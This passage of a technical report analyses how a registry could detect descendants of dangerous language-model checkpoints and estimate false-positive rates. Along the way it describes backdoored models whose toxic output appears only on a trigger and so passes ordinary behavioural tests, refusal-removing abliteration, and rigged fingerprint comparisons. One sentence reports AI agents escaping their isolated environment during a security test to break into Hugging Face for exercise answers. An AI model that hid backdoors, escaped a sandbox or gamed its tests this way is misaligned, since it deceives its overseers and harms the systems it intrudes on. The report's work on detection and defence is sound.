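### What behavioural tests can and cannot show

The most direct way to look for a dangerous trait is to ask the model questions and judge its answers. If it repeatedly gives dangerous advice, the investigator can identify the trait without having to explain the model's weights. The internal tests also depend on such judgements. Hurtado used a second language model to decide which checkpoints had stopped refusing requests, and Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers used to train their predictor.

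Finding no bad answers is much weaker evidence. Bao and colleagues' backdoored models gave toxic answers to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger but to only 0.3% to 0.5% of prompts without it. An examiner who sent 200 ordinary prompts would expect at most one toxic answer, and sending more would not help, because none would contain the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' models could pass a standard set of questions for a similar reason.

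Behavioural tests also make errors. The test that Nghiem and colleagues used as their ground truth has 72 questions and classifies a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 can be graded. A harmless model that gives one misaligned answer per 72 questions on average will reach five about 0.3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% will reach five about 6.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 8%, which the test should catch, will pass 31% of the time. These figures assume independent answers, and asking more questions would lower all three error rates.

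The examiner also has to decide what counts as dangerous. When Hurtado had a second judge grade 59 of the models for harmful content instead of missing refusals, the two judges disagreed on four. Three of those four answered harmful requests without producing anything the second judge considered harmful. An abliteration test can correctly flag models like these because their refusals are gone, but that doesn't show that they are dangerous.

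The gap is wider for a trait such as emergent misalignment, which need not affect refusals, so there is no particular reason to expect either of Hurtado's signals to detect it. An investigator should therefore choose the test based on the trait the registry records for the listed checkpoint.

### Siblings that are not harmless

Some models built on the same base have lost part of their safety training by accident. Bao and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on small or innocent-looking datasets weakened a model's safeguards. Nghiem and colleagues used a dataset of school mathematics problems as a harmless control, but nine of the 39 checkpoints from training Mistral on it crossed the 6% threshold for misaligned answers. When the team left that dataset out of the predictor's training, the predictor missed all nine.

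An investigator can't infer that a sibling model is harmless from the description of its training data, because a model can become misaligned even when that data sounds harmless. This doesn't always happen. In the extreme-sports experiment, the models trained on careful stories ended up giving misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time.

Unnoticed dangerous siblings also inflate the measured false-positive rate. Suppose a registry assembles 1,000 siblings that it assumes are harmless, but 30 of them have the trait. A test with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% will flag 27 of the 30 and about 19 of the other 970. The registry would count all 46 as false alarms and report a rate of 4.6%, more than twice the real one. If it raised the test's threshold to lower that figure, the test would miss some dangerous models it had been catching.

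## Measuring the false-positive rate among siblings

A high similarity score is evidence of descent only if harmless siblings rarely score as high, and a registry would have to measure that rate itself.

### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026 the head of one Korean startup accused another of copying a Chinese model. He apologised two days later, because unrelated models turned out to be just as similar. The dispute was about supposedly independent models, not siblings, but it shows that an investigator with no comparison group can mistake ordinary similarity for evidence of copying.

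The accused company, Upstage, was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean models from scratch, which Upstage took to mean starting from random weights. It released its model, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, published a report claiming that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, short lists of numbers that rescale the values passing through each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), a longer account in Korean, gives a cosine similarity of 0.989 and says that Ko expected about 0.38 for independent models.

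Ko's comparison couldn't support that expectation because it didn't measure how similar two unrelated models are at the same layer. According to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*, he compared the similarity between Solar and GLM at the same layer with the similarity between different layers of one model.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public check the next day, Digital Today reported. Kim showed saved checkpoints and the training logs, including a curve of the model's error over time. A model that starts from random weights makes many errors at first, whereas a copy of GLM would have started with few. He also pointed out that LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and that other models score around 0.99 on the same measure.

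They score so high because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive. If two lists each have average m and standard deviation s, and their ups and downs are unrelated, their cosine is

cos = m² / (m² + s²)

When s is a tenth of m, the cosine is 0.99, entirely because of the shared average. Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine removes this effect and gives the Pearson correlation. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company's re-examination of its own claim, reports both measures.

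| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tune and its parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Ko's original measure, Microsoft's Phi resembled GLM more closely than Solar did. He would have found the problem before publishing if he had compared GLM with a single unrelated model.

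Ko deleted the report and argued instead that Upstage had reused GLM's training code. Kim rejected this too, saying that the major developers don't publish such code, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Ko apologised on 3 January. According to SBS's *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과…"검증 엄밀하지 못해*, he wrote that the cosine similarity of LayerNorm weights can't by itself settle whether two models share weights, and that he hadn't checked rigorously enough before publishing.

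The re-examination does not rule out that Solar was derived from another model either. Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to tell whether one model derives from another, and recommends running other fingerprints. Upstage's best evidence was its training record, which Ko had not seen when he made the accusation.

### Choosing the harmless models

A registry's comparison group should include the siblings that are easiest to mistake for the listed checkpoint, because a false-positive rate measured on randomly downloaded models will underestimate how often those siblings are wrongly flagged.

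A model's close relatives can score higher than its true base. *TokenPrint* (2026), a fingerprint based on output behaviour, ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to each of five models that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 reasoning model into an existing base. The true base ranked first for only one of the five. For two others, the developer's instruction-trained version of the same base scored higher (0.58 to 0.57 and 0.32 to 0.29). For another, the closest match was a different R1 distillation built on a different Qwen base, so similar training seems to have affected the score more than a shared base did.

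False-positive rates can be high when the negatives come from the same family. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* tested an older method on false claims of descent within two families of image classifiers. The method accepted 10% of them in one family and 18% in the other.

For a dangerous research checkpoint, at least five groups of harmless models deserve a place in the test.

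| Harmless models | Why a test might flag them |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes made with the same software, settings and amount of training | Their weight differences may have a similar size and respond to the same inputs |
| Fine-tunes on the same data without the harmful part | They learned the same subject and format |
| Role-play models | They write threats and lies in character, which a judge may mistake for misalignment |
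| Safety-hardened models | Their training changes refusals, as abliteration does, but in the opposite direction |
| The experiment's own harmless control | It differs from the dangerous model in little except the trait |

Testing whether a model descends from the listed checkpoint requires different negatives from testing whether it has the harmful trait. A second team's model trained on the same harmful data has the trait but doesn't descend from the checkpoint, so it is a negative only for descent, while a repaired copy of the checkpoint is a negative only for the trait. If a registry used one set of "harmless siblings" for both tests, it would leave out the second team's model, which may be the hardest negative for descent.

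*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports distances between models that show why close controls matter. Its fingerprint describes a model by the singular values and eigenvalues of two kinds of attention matrix in the first eight layers. Qwen2.5-7B is 0.6330 from its ordinary Instruct version and also 0.6330 from an abliterated version, presumably because the abliteration left those matrices alone. Unrelated models are more than 44 away, so the fingerprint separates related from unrelated models well, as intended. But if the maintainers of a registry listed the abliterated model and tested only unrelated negatives, they would not discover that the ordinary Instruct version looks the same.

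The registry should report a separate rate for each group, because an average can hide a serious failure in one group. For example, a test might flag 0.1% of ordinary siblings and half of all safety-hardened ones. On 990 ordinary siblings and ten hardened ones, it would raise about six false alarms, an overall rate of 0.6%. Yet safety researchers who submitted their own hardened models would have about half of them falsely flagged.

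Someone also has to confirm that the siblings are siblings. *modelDNA* does not treat the uploader's base_model field as ground truth, because the tool exists to check that field. If an uploader hid that a model descends from the listed checkpoint, the registry would count a correct match as a false alarm. Checking the few highest-scoring siblings individually would catch most such mistakes.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

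A measured error rate is trustworthy only if nobody used the test models to design the test. A registry could proceed as follows:

1. Collect siblings and record who made each one, with what data and what training recipe.
2. Divide them into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all the models from one uploader or recipe on the same side.
3. Use the calibration set to choose everything adjustable: the prompts, the sibling average to subtract, the scaling and the threshold. Write these choices down with a date.
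4. Run the test once on the other set and count the false alarms in each group.
5. After any change to the method, collect new test models.

Step 2 divides the models by recipe because a new recipe can shift the scores. A lower learning rate alone pushed two of Khilar's harmless models over the threshold. The registry also has to repeat the procedure for each base, since a threshold set on other bases can flag every safe model, as happened with Mistral.

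Researchers often publish thresholds that they chose and tested on the same models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng set theirs at a distance of 24 because accuracy peaked there, at 99.6%, on a benchmark of 65 models from seven bases, and they reported that peak as their result. This probably inflated the reported accuracy only slightly, because accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26. Even so, one heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 was 23.25 away from its ancestor, so a threshold of 23 would have missed it. Telling siblings from descendants is much harder than telling related models from unrelated ones, so choosing a threshold on the test models could inflate the reported accuracy far more there.

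The prompts also need to be held constant. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used REEF, the activation-based fingerprint, to compare Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models on five sets of text. The similarities were between 0.19 and 0.24 on questions designed to elicit false answers, and between 0.59 and 0.68 on a standard collection of film-review sentences. An investigator who used the first set to choose a threshold of 0.5 would see no false positives on it, but would wrongly flag all seven models on the second.

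A simple threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. If n calibration siblings and a new sibling come from the same population, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration siblings, that is 1%. But 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the registry might have drawn. A set that happens to contain no high scorers would put the threshold too low, and for one set in twenty the real rate would be above 3%. Measuring the rate on the separate test set is meant to reveal this.

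### What a small sample can support

Finding no false alarms does not show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none among n independent siblings is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For very small samples the exact formula gives a lower figure.

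| Siblings tested, no false alarms | Upper 95% limit | False alarms per 100,000 siblings at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 39,000 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Khilar's check on other recipes used six harmless models, and Zeng and colleagues' test of AWM used 90 unrelated pairs. With no false alarms in n comparisons, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 3/n. One false alarm raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Two false alarms in 1,000 siblings therefore give a best estimate of 0.2% and an upper limit of 0.63%.

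Showing that a false-positive rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent siblings. That is roughly twice the 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August 2026, and those are spread over many bases.

A registry can often accept a higher false-positive rate, but even that rate may be too low to demonstrate. If a base has 1,000 fine-tunes, five of which descend from the listed checkpoint, and a test catches all five, its false-positive rate must be below about 0.06% for nine in ten flags to be correct. Demonstrating this would take around 5,400 harmless siblings, more than five times as many as exist.

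For a base of that size, the registry could instead score every public fine-tune and count exactly how many exceed the threshold. It would then need the statistics only for models uploaded later. It would still have to investigate each high scorer, because a high score could come from either a false alarm or a descendant that nobody knew about.

The chance of a false match also depends on how many entries the registry has. If it lists 50 dangerous checkpoints on one base and each comparison has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless sibling has up to a 5% chance of matching at least one of them.

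### Why siblings are not independent samples

The 3/n rule assumes that each sibling is an independent trial, but siblings often come in clusters. One uploader may publish ten versions from the same script, and hundreds of hobbyists may follow the same tutorial with the same public dataset. If one of these models resembles the listed checkpoint, the others probably do too.

Merged models that share a component also tend to resemble each other. Suppose the weight differences of fine-tunes A, B and C from the base are orthogonal and equal in length. An even merge of A and B then has a cosine of 0.5 with an even merge of A and C. If A resembles the listed checkpoint, the test may flag both merges, along with every other model that contains a large share of A.

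Correlated siblings, like correlated answers from one model, count as fewer independent ones. For clusters of m models with a correlation of r within each cluster, the effective number is the actual number divided by about 1 + (m − 1)r. For example, a test on 300 siblings, ten from each of 30 uploaders, might produce no false alarms. If all 300 were independent, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 1%. With r = 0.5, they count as about 55, and the limit is 5.3%. If the models from each uploader always pass or fail together, they count as 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

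(When there are no false alarms, the flags can't reveal what r is. The investigator can estimate it from the scores, by checking whether models from one uploader score more alike than models from different uploaders.)

Counting pairs of models as separate trials also overstates the sample size. *modelDNA* had no false positives on 107 negatives, which would put an upper limit of 2.8% on the false-positive rate if the pairs were independent. But some of the negatives compare the same 13 suspects with several wrong parents from other families, and the rest compare those parents with each other. Thirteen independent trials would give a limit of 21%, and the appropriate figure is somewhere in between. That figure applies only to models from different families, because the set contains no siblings.

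The test set needs both siblings that the research team trains itself and siblings that it downloads. The team could train 300 LoRA fine-tunes, varying the data, seeds and learning rates, and it may have to do so for the hardest groups because few such models are public. But those models would all reflect the team's habits, and downloaded models add variety that a single team can't produce.

### Estimating rates too small to count

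Two methods can estimate a very low false-positive rate without hundreds of thousands of siblings, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing data.

One option is to use a test whose chance of a false match can be calculated from its design, such as a test for randomly picked planted answers or for the order of the listed checkpoint's training data. The calculation needs no sample of siblings, but it assumes that the registry's records are right. If staff attach the wrong file to one entry in 10,000, a calculated risk of one in a million can understate the real risk. The calculation also applies only to descent, so it can't provide an error rate for a test of the dangerous trait.

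The other way is to fit a curve to the siblings' scores and extend it beyond the highest one. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose 50 siblings have centred cosines that average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a suspect scores 0.10, which is five standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal curve, one sibling in 3.5 million would score that high. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives one in 1,500. Among 100,000 siblings, the normal curve predicts no false matches and the t-distribution predicts about 67. With only 50 scores, an investigator often couldn't tell which curve was right.

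Statisticians sometimes fit a curve to only the highest scores, so that the shape of the middle of the distribution doesn't affect the fit. This leaves few data points, since the top 5% of 300 siblings is 15 models.

No fitted curve can account for a kind of model that is missing from the sample. A recipe used by 1 in 1,000 siblings has about a 74% chance of being absent from a random sample of 300. If every model made with that recipe matches the listed checkpoint, the true false-positive rate is at least 1 in 1,000, even if the curve gives an estimate of 1 in a million. Deliberately looking for siblings with unusual recipes is therefore more useful than refining the curve.

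### False matches that someone arranges

All these rates come from honest tests on models that nobody selected to produce a match. An accuser with something to gain may rig the test. Zhang, Xu and Zheng showed that an accuser who controls the text fed into the models can make unrelated models appear related under some fingerprints that depend on that text. They raised the HuRef similarity between Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

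Their own fingerprint uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of text. They also tried to train Llama 2 7B until its fingerprint matched that of Qwen2.5-7B. The model lost most of its ability to predict text, yet its fingerprint stayed about 53 away from Qwen's and only 6 from its original. This result is encouraging, but the test covers one pair of models and the attacks the designers thought of.

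A registry that uses text-dependent fingerprints can protect harmless developers by not letting the accuser choose the inputs. The registry could fix the inputs when it lists the checkpoint, before the suspect model exists, or draw them at random from a large public collection after both sides have handed over their models. It should then run the same inputs on the sibling comparison group, because text that makes unrelated models look alike should raise the siblings' scores too.

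## What a registry can do with a match

A registry needs to know how likely a flag is to be right before acting on it. That likelihood depends on the test's error rates and on how many of the models tested are real descendants.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a collection holds D descendants of a listed checkpoint and N harmless models. A test with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f will flag about tD of the descendants and fN of the harmless models, so

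precision = tD / (tD + fN)

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026. If 20 of them descend from one listed checkpoint, a test that detects 90% of descendants would find 18. The 20 is invented, because nobody knows the real number.

| False-positive rate | Harmless models flagged | Precision | Harmless models flagged per descendant found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 16,657 | 0.1% | 925 |
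| 1% | 1,514 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 151 | 11% | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 92% | 0.08 |

Hurtado measured the 11% rate for the abliteration test. That test checks for missing refusals, not descent, so the first row only shows the effect of an error rate of that size. The lowest rate, 1 in 100,000, is probably achievable only with a test such as a planted identifier.

The test's precision depends heavily on the number of descendants, and the figure of 20 is invented. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 11% if there were 200 descendants and 0.1% if there were two.

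A registry can improve these figures by comparing a listed checkpoint only with models built on the same base. Suppose 5,000 of the derivatives share that base, including all 20 descendants. A false-positive rate of 1% then produces about 50 false flags instead of 1,514, and precision rises to 27%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision reaches 78%. Lineage tests that can't tell siblings apart are therefore still worth running first, since they would rule out 97% of the models in this example.

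### Many entries on one list

The more checkpoints a registry lists, the more likely a harmless model is to match one by mistake. With 100 checkpoints and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per comparison, a harmless model has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of matching at least one. Among the Qwen derivatives, about 14,400 harmless models would match.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the same few odd models match every entry, the share could be as low as 0.1%. If no model ever matches two entries, it is 10%.

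To keep the overall false-match rate at 0.1% with 100 entries, the registry could let each comparison wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 100,000. It would have to raise its thresholds as the list grew, and would therefore miss more descendants. Sorting the entries by base also helps, because each suspect then needs fewer comparisons. If only five of the 100 checkpoints share the suspect's base, and each comparison has a 0.1% false-match rate, the suspect's chance of a false match is 0.5%.

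### What a second test adds

A registry can screen every model with a test that takes little compute, then run a more demanding test on the models the first test flags. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, only 1,532 models would go on to the second test.

How much the second test helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it also detects 90% of the descendants it checks, both tests will detect 16.2 of the original 20 on average.

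| Share of the first test's false flags that the second repeats | Harmless models still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 52% |
| 10% | 151 | 10% |
| 50% | 757 | 2.1% |
| 100% | 1,514 | 1.1% |

If the tests err independently and the second also has a 1% false-positive rate, the top row applies. If they err on exactly the same models, adding the second test gives a slightly worse result than using the first alone (1.1% against 1.2%), because it misses two descendants and rules out no false positives.

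Two measures of weight similarity are likely to share many errors. Both will probably be too high if the investigator subtracted the wrong base, or if a sibling happens to use the listed checkpoint's training settings. A planted identifier fails for other reasons, such as a leaked list of prompts, so it is a better second check on a weight comparison than another similarity measure would be.

The registry has to measure the second test's error rate on models that the first test wrongly flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary models built on the same base could be far too low. To show that the second test repeats fewer than 1% of the first test's false flags, the registry would need about 300 wrongly flagged models, and the second test would have to clear them all. If the first test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the registry would have to screen about 30,000 harmless models to find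 that many.

### When to act

Acting against a harmless model does some damage, and so does leaving a real descendant alone. Let p be the probability that the match is real, C_F the cost of acting against a harmless model, and C_M the cost of failing to act against a real descendant. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C_F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pC_M. Acting is better when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

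If missing a descendant is as harmful as a false accusation, the registry should act when p is above 50%. If missing a descendant is nine times as harmful, it should act when p is above 10%.

The last column of the first table gives another way to state this rule. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags 84 harmless models for each descendant it finds, so removing every flagged model would make sense only if leaving one descendant online did more than 84 times as much harm as wrongly removing one harmless model.

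Nikolić and colleagues give examples of the harms to count for each type of error. A false match may lead to a lawsuit or an investigation, or force developers to withdraw a product and retrain it from a clean parent. A missed match leaves a problematic model in use. For a dangerous research checkpoint, C_M should include only the harm that the registry's action would prevent. If ten other websites host the same model, removing one copy prevents little harm, so the registry needs stronger evidence to justify the removal.

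Precision is an average over all flagged models, and some deserve more suspicion than others. For a single suspect, the registry can use the likelihood ratio instead. In the example, the prior odds are 20 to 151,428, or about 1 to 7,600. A test that flags 90% of descendants and 1% of harmless models has a likelihood ratio of 90, which leaves the odds at 1 to 84. If the suspect gives enough planted answers to pass a threshold that 90% of descendants reach but at most 0.7 in a million harmless models do, the ratio is about 1.3 million and the odds become 170 to 1. The probability p that the suspect is a descendant is then 99.4%, provided that the registry's records are correct and nobody has leaked the prompts.

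### From a private question to removal

A mistaken removal does much more damage than an unnecessary question, so the registry can ask about a model when the evidence is weak and save removal for when it is strong.

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One similarity score above the threshold | Run another kind of test and ask the uploader privately about the model's history |
| Two tests with different weaknesses agree | Have a specialist review the case, with a temporary hold on downloads if the trait is serious |
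| An identical hash or a confirmed planted identifier | Remove the model, explain why and offer an appeal |
| Dangerous behaviour without a match | Pass the case to the hosting site to judge under its own rules |

Companies that make DNA to order already use graduated responses like this. They check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms, and even a respectable customer can trigger a flag. In June 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, ordered three pieces of DNA for work on tests that detect mpox and related viruses. The supplier found sequence from variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and required NIST to go through follow-up checks. A research laboratory with permission to study a listed checkpoint would be in a similar position, and the registry would resolve the match by asking the laboratory about it.

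The US screening guidance of 2010 also limited when a supplier should follow up on an order. It recommended doing so when the order's best match was unique to a listed organism or toxin, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. An equivalent rule would have a registry follow up only when a suspect model resembles the listed checkpoint more than it resembles any known harmless sibling. That would cut many false flags, but how well it works would depend on how many siblings the registry has collected.

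Human review is the expensive part of this process. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper on DNA screening from an American think tank, notes that the screening tools are fairly cheap to use, but reviewing flagged sequences generally takes highly skilled labour. A specialist who spent two hours on each of the 1,532 flags in the example would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to find 18 descendants. A temporary hold should therefore have a fixed end date. Otherwise, a backlog could keep a harmless model offline for months, which would affect its developer in much the same way as removal.

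A registry needs to check even the strongest evidence before removing a model. An identical hash proves that the suspect is the listed file, but not that the uploader lacks permission to share it. The registry can treat a planted identifier as confirmed only after checking that the prompts that reveal it had not leaked.

### What model hubs do now

Hugging Face mostly judges models by their apparent purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that somebody designed it for those uses. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (a tool for removing refusals). In early October the company took down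 a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It left similar models up, including some from the same uploader, and did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had treated them differently.

A rule about purpose is easy to apply to a model with an incriminating name, but it doesn't help with the case a registry is meant for, which is a dangerous checkpoint with an innocent name.

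Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to the site's *Moderation* page. That is a poor way to handle a similarity score. In the Solar Open dispute, a public accusation lacked a comparison with unrelated models, which came only afterwards. A registry would need a private way to contact the hub and the uploader.

Hugging Face seems to do little automatic checking of what its hosted models produce. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites a review by the watchdog AI Forensics of nearly 500 Spaces, which are apps that let people use a model in a web browser. The review found signs of output moderation in 3% of them. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Comparing a model with a registry is a smaller job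 than scanning everything, because the hub needs to do it only when someone uploads a model or the registry changes.

When one hub removes models, users may just upload them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save those models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If the two sites had shared a list of hashes, Hugging Face could have recognised unmodified copies when they were uploaded.

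### Lists that already exist

No public registry of dangerous language-model checkpoints appears to exist, though some existing collections partly serve this purpose. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, which records harmful events but not the model files behind them. Hurtado assembled 273 checkpoints and calls the collection a registry, but its purpose is to test detectors, and it includes harmless models as well as abliterated ones.

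The closest thing to a hazard registry covers image models. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes a list of hashes that the child-safety charity Thorn maintains. Each hash identifies a model verified as optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse, for example because its maker trained it on such images. Invoke, an image-generation software company, uses the list to block uploads and checks the models it already holds whenever Thorn adds an entry.

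Civitai requires a user who reports a model to supply evidence that the model itself produced the offending image. If staff confirm a problem, they remove the model and add its hash to Civitai's own list, which blocks later uploads of the same model. A daily job also searches for copies among the models already on the site. By Civitai's count, the site had removed 258 models optimised for abuse images and blocked 380 attempts to upload one.

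Invoke has had no matches. That could mean nobody tried to upload a listed model, or that people uploaded altered copies that an ordinary hash would not match. Portnoff and Simpson give no false-positive or false-negative rate for either list. With exact hashes, nearly all false matches would come from listing the wrong models, so the verification step matters more than the matching.

Civitai reports that it took down 282 models because they could produce abuse images, whether or not anyone had built them for that, and that 15 returned after somebody added safeguards. A registry of language models would also need a way to readmit repaired descendants of a dangerous model.

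### DNA screening as a comparison

DNA screening has published error figures, which the model lists lack. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders automatically. It cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, such as runs of 30 or 42 DNA letters, and looks for exact matches with pieces of dangerous organisms or with variants of those pieces that the designers worked out in advance. The designers leave out any piece that also occurs in harmless organisms.

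The team ran the system on more than 150,000 real orders from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. The team checked the matches one by one and found no random false alarms. If the orders were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 1 in 50,000, but they weren't fully independent, since some customers ordered many variants of one gene.

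Nearly two in five of the denied genes came from relatives of a listed virus, not from the listed virus itself. Baum and colleagues don't count these as false alarms, because virtually all of the relatives also cause disease in people or animals, and laboratories that work with them should already have permission. A model registry can't make the same argument, because most siblings of a dangerous checkpoint are harmless. A registry that denied relatives as often as SecureDNA does would accuse many innocent developers.

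Exact matching also works better for DNA than for models. A dangerous virus needs certain sequences to function, so a modified version will still contain many of them or predictable variants of them. Further fine-tuning can leave a model with no part that exactly matches the earlier version.

The registry could still copy SecureDNA's practice of removing common pieces from its list. For the same purpose, it could drop any planted prompt to which a harmless sibling gives the expected answer, or subtract the average weight difference of many siblings.

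### Listing descent or danger

A registry has to decide whether an entry means "this model comes from a dangerous checkpoint" or "this model is dangerous".

Descent is the easier claim to defend because it doesn't change after the model is made and other people can check it. With a planted identifier, the registry can also calculate the chance of error. But a list of descendants includes repaired copies and misses dangerous models that were trained separately.

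People care about whether a model is dangerous, and testing for that can work without any list of known models. AI Forensics built a prototype that tests apps on Hugging Face and reports which ones can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *Unmoderated by Design*, the group's paper, concludes that this kind of automatic detection is technically feasible. It helps that the behaviour is easy to trigger, since seven of the nine top models that the group had tested earlier complied with a single plain instruction. The same approach would miss a language model whose bad behaviour depends on a secret phrase.

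A model can also be capable of harm without being built for it. Invoke told Portnoff and Simpson that it could not reliably distinguish models built to undress people in pictures from models that merely can, because the evidence of purpose is often in the advertising rather than the file. An abliterated language model used for security research raises the same problem.

A registry can record descent and behaviour separately, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. Each entry would give the evidence of descent, then list any behavioural tests with their dates and results. A hub could remove an exact copy of the listed checkpoint at once, since its trait is already known. If a descendant had been trained further, the hub would wait for a behavioural test, and if the test showed that the trait was gone, it could leave the model online with a note about its ancestry. The entry for the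 separately trained model would list test results but make no claim of descent from the listed checkpoint.

Separate records would also stop a hub from counting one piece of evidence twice. A behavioural test that finds the trait makes descent somewhat more likely, but harmful siblings trained on the same data would be just as likely to show the trait, so the test can't replace a second test for descent.

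### What the registry has to store

To run the tests in full, a registry would need:

- the hash of the exact base file, and hashes of the listed checkpoint in its common formats
- the listed checkpoint's weight difference, ΔL
- the weight differences of harmless siblings, the team's controls and its repeat runs
- the fine-tuning examples, in the order the training used them
- the planted prompts and answers, with a record of who has seen them
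- the thresholds, with the date on which the registry fixed them

The registry can publish the hashes, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Most of its other records are sensitive. Anyone who has ΔL can add it to the public base to get the dangerous model, so storing only the difference is no safer than storing the model. A rank-16 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has 42 million numbers, which take up only 84 megabytes in a 16-bit format and can be copied in seconds. The repeat runs are just as dangerous as the original, and the training examples would let somebody train another dangerous model.

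A collection like this would attract thieves. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, a French news story, recounts several break-ins at AI companies in 2026. During a security test that summer, AI agents from OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their exercises. Intruders at Fireworks, which trains and runs open models for customers, viewed the unfinished weights of some customers' models. At least nine AI development platforms reported intrusions in October alone.

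SecureDNA's designers tried to ensure that nobody holds a readable copy of the whole list. The database stores only keyed hashes, which are useless without a secret key that is split among several servers. In the designers' example, any three of five servers can process an order together. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, found that the system protected the list's secrecy less well than its designers intended. A later version fixed an authentication flaw.

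Keyed hashing would suit a registry's planted prompts or file hashes, but not ΔL, because two similar sets of weights have completely different hashes. A standard technique called random projection could help with ΔL. The registry would choose k random patterns of plus and minus signs, each as long as ΔL, and store only these k sums:

sⱼ = (1/√k) Σᵢ εⱼᵢ ΔLᵢ, where each εⱼᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

A hub would compute the same sums for the suspect's weight difference. The cosine between the two short lists of sums is close to the cosine between the full differences, with a typical error of about 1/√k for k sums. With 100,000 sums the error is about 0.003, which is small compared with the gap between a cosine of 0.24 and one of 0.71. The hub can still subtract the sibling average, because projecting a difference gives the same result as subtracting the projections. The 100,000 sums are also far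 too few to reconstruct 42 million trained numbers.

The team that made the model could then keep the full weights offline for the rare case that needs a closer look. It could keep the planted prompts and the training data offline too, or leave them with a separate custodian so that one break-in would not expose everything.

The registry may also need to record who is allowed to have a listed checkpoint. SecureDNA gives authorised laboratories exemption tokens, which let them order particular dangerous sequences. A research team replicating another team's experiment could hold a similar token for one checkpoint, so that a hosting site would not remove the team's private copy.

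### How an accused developer can appeal

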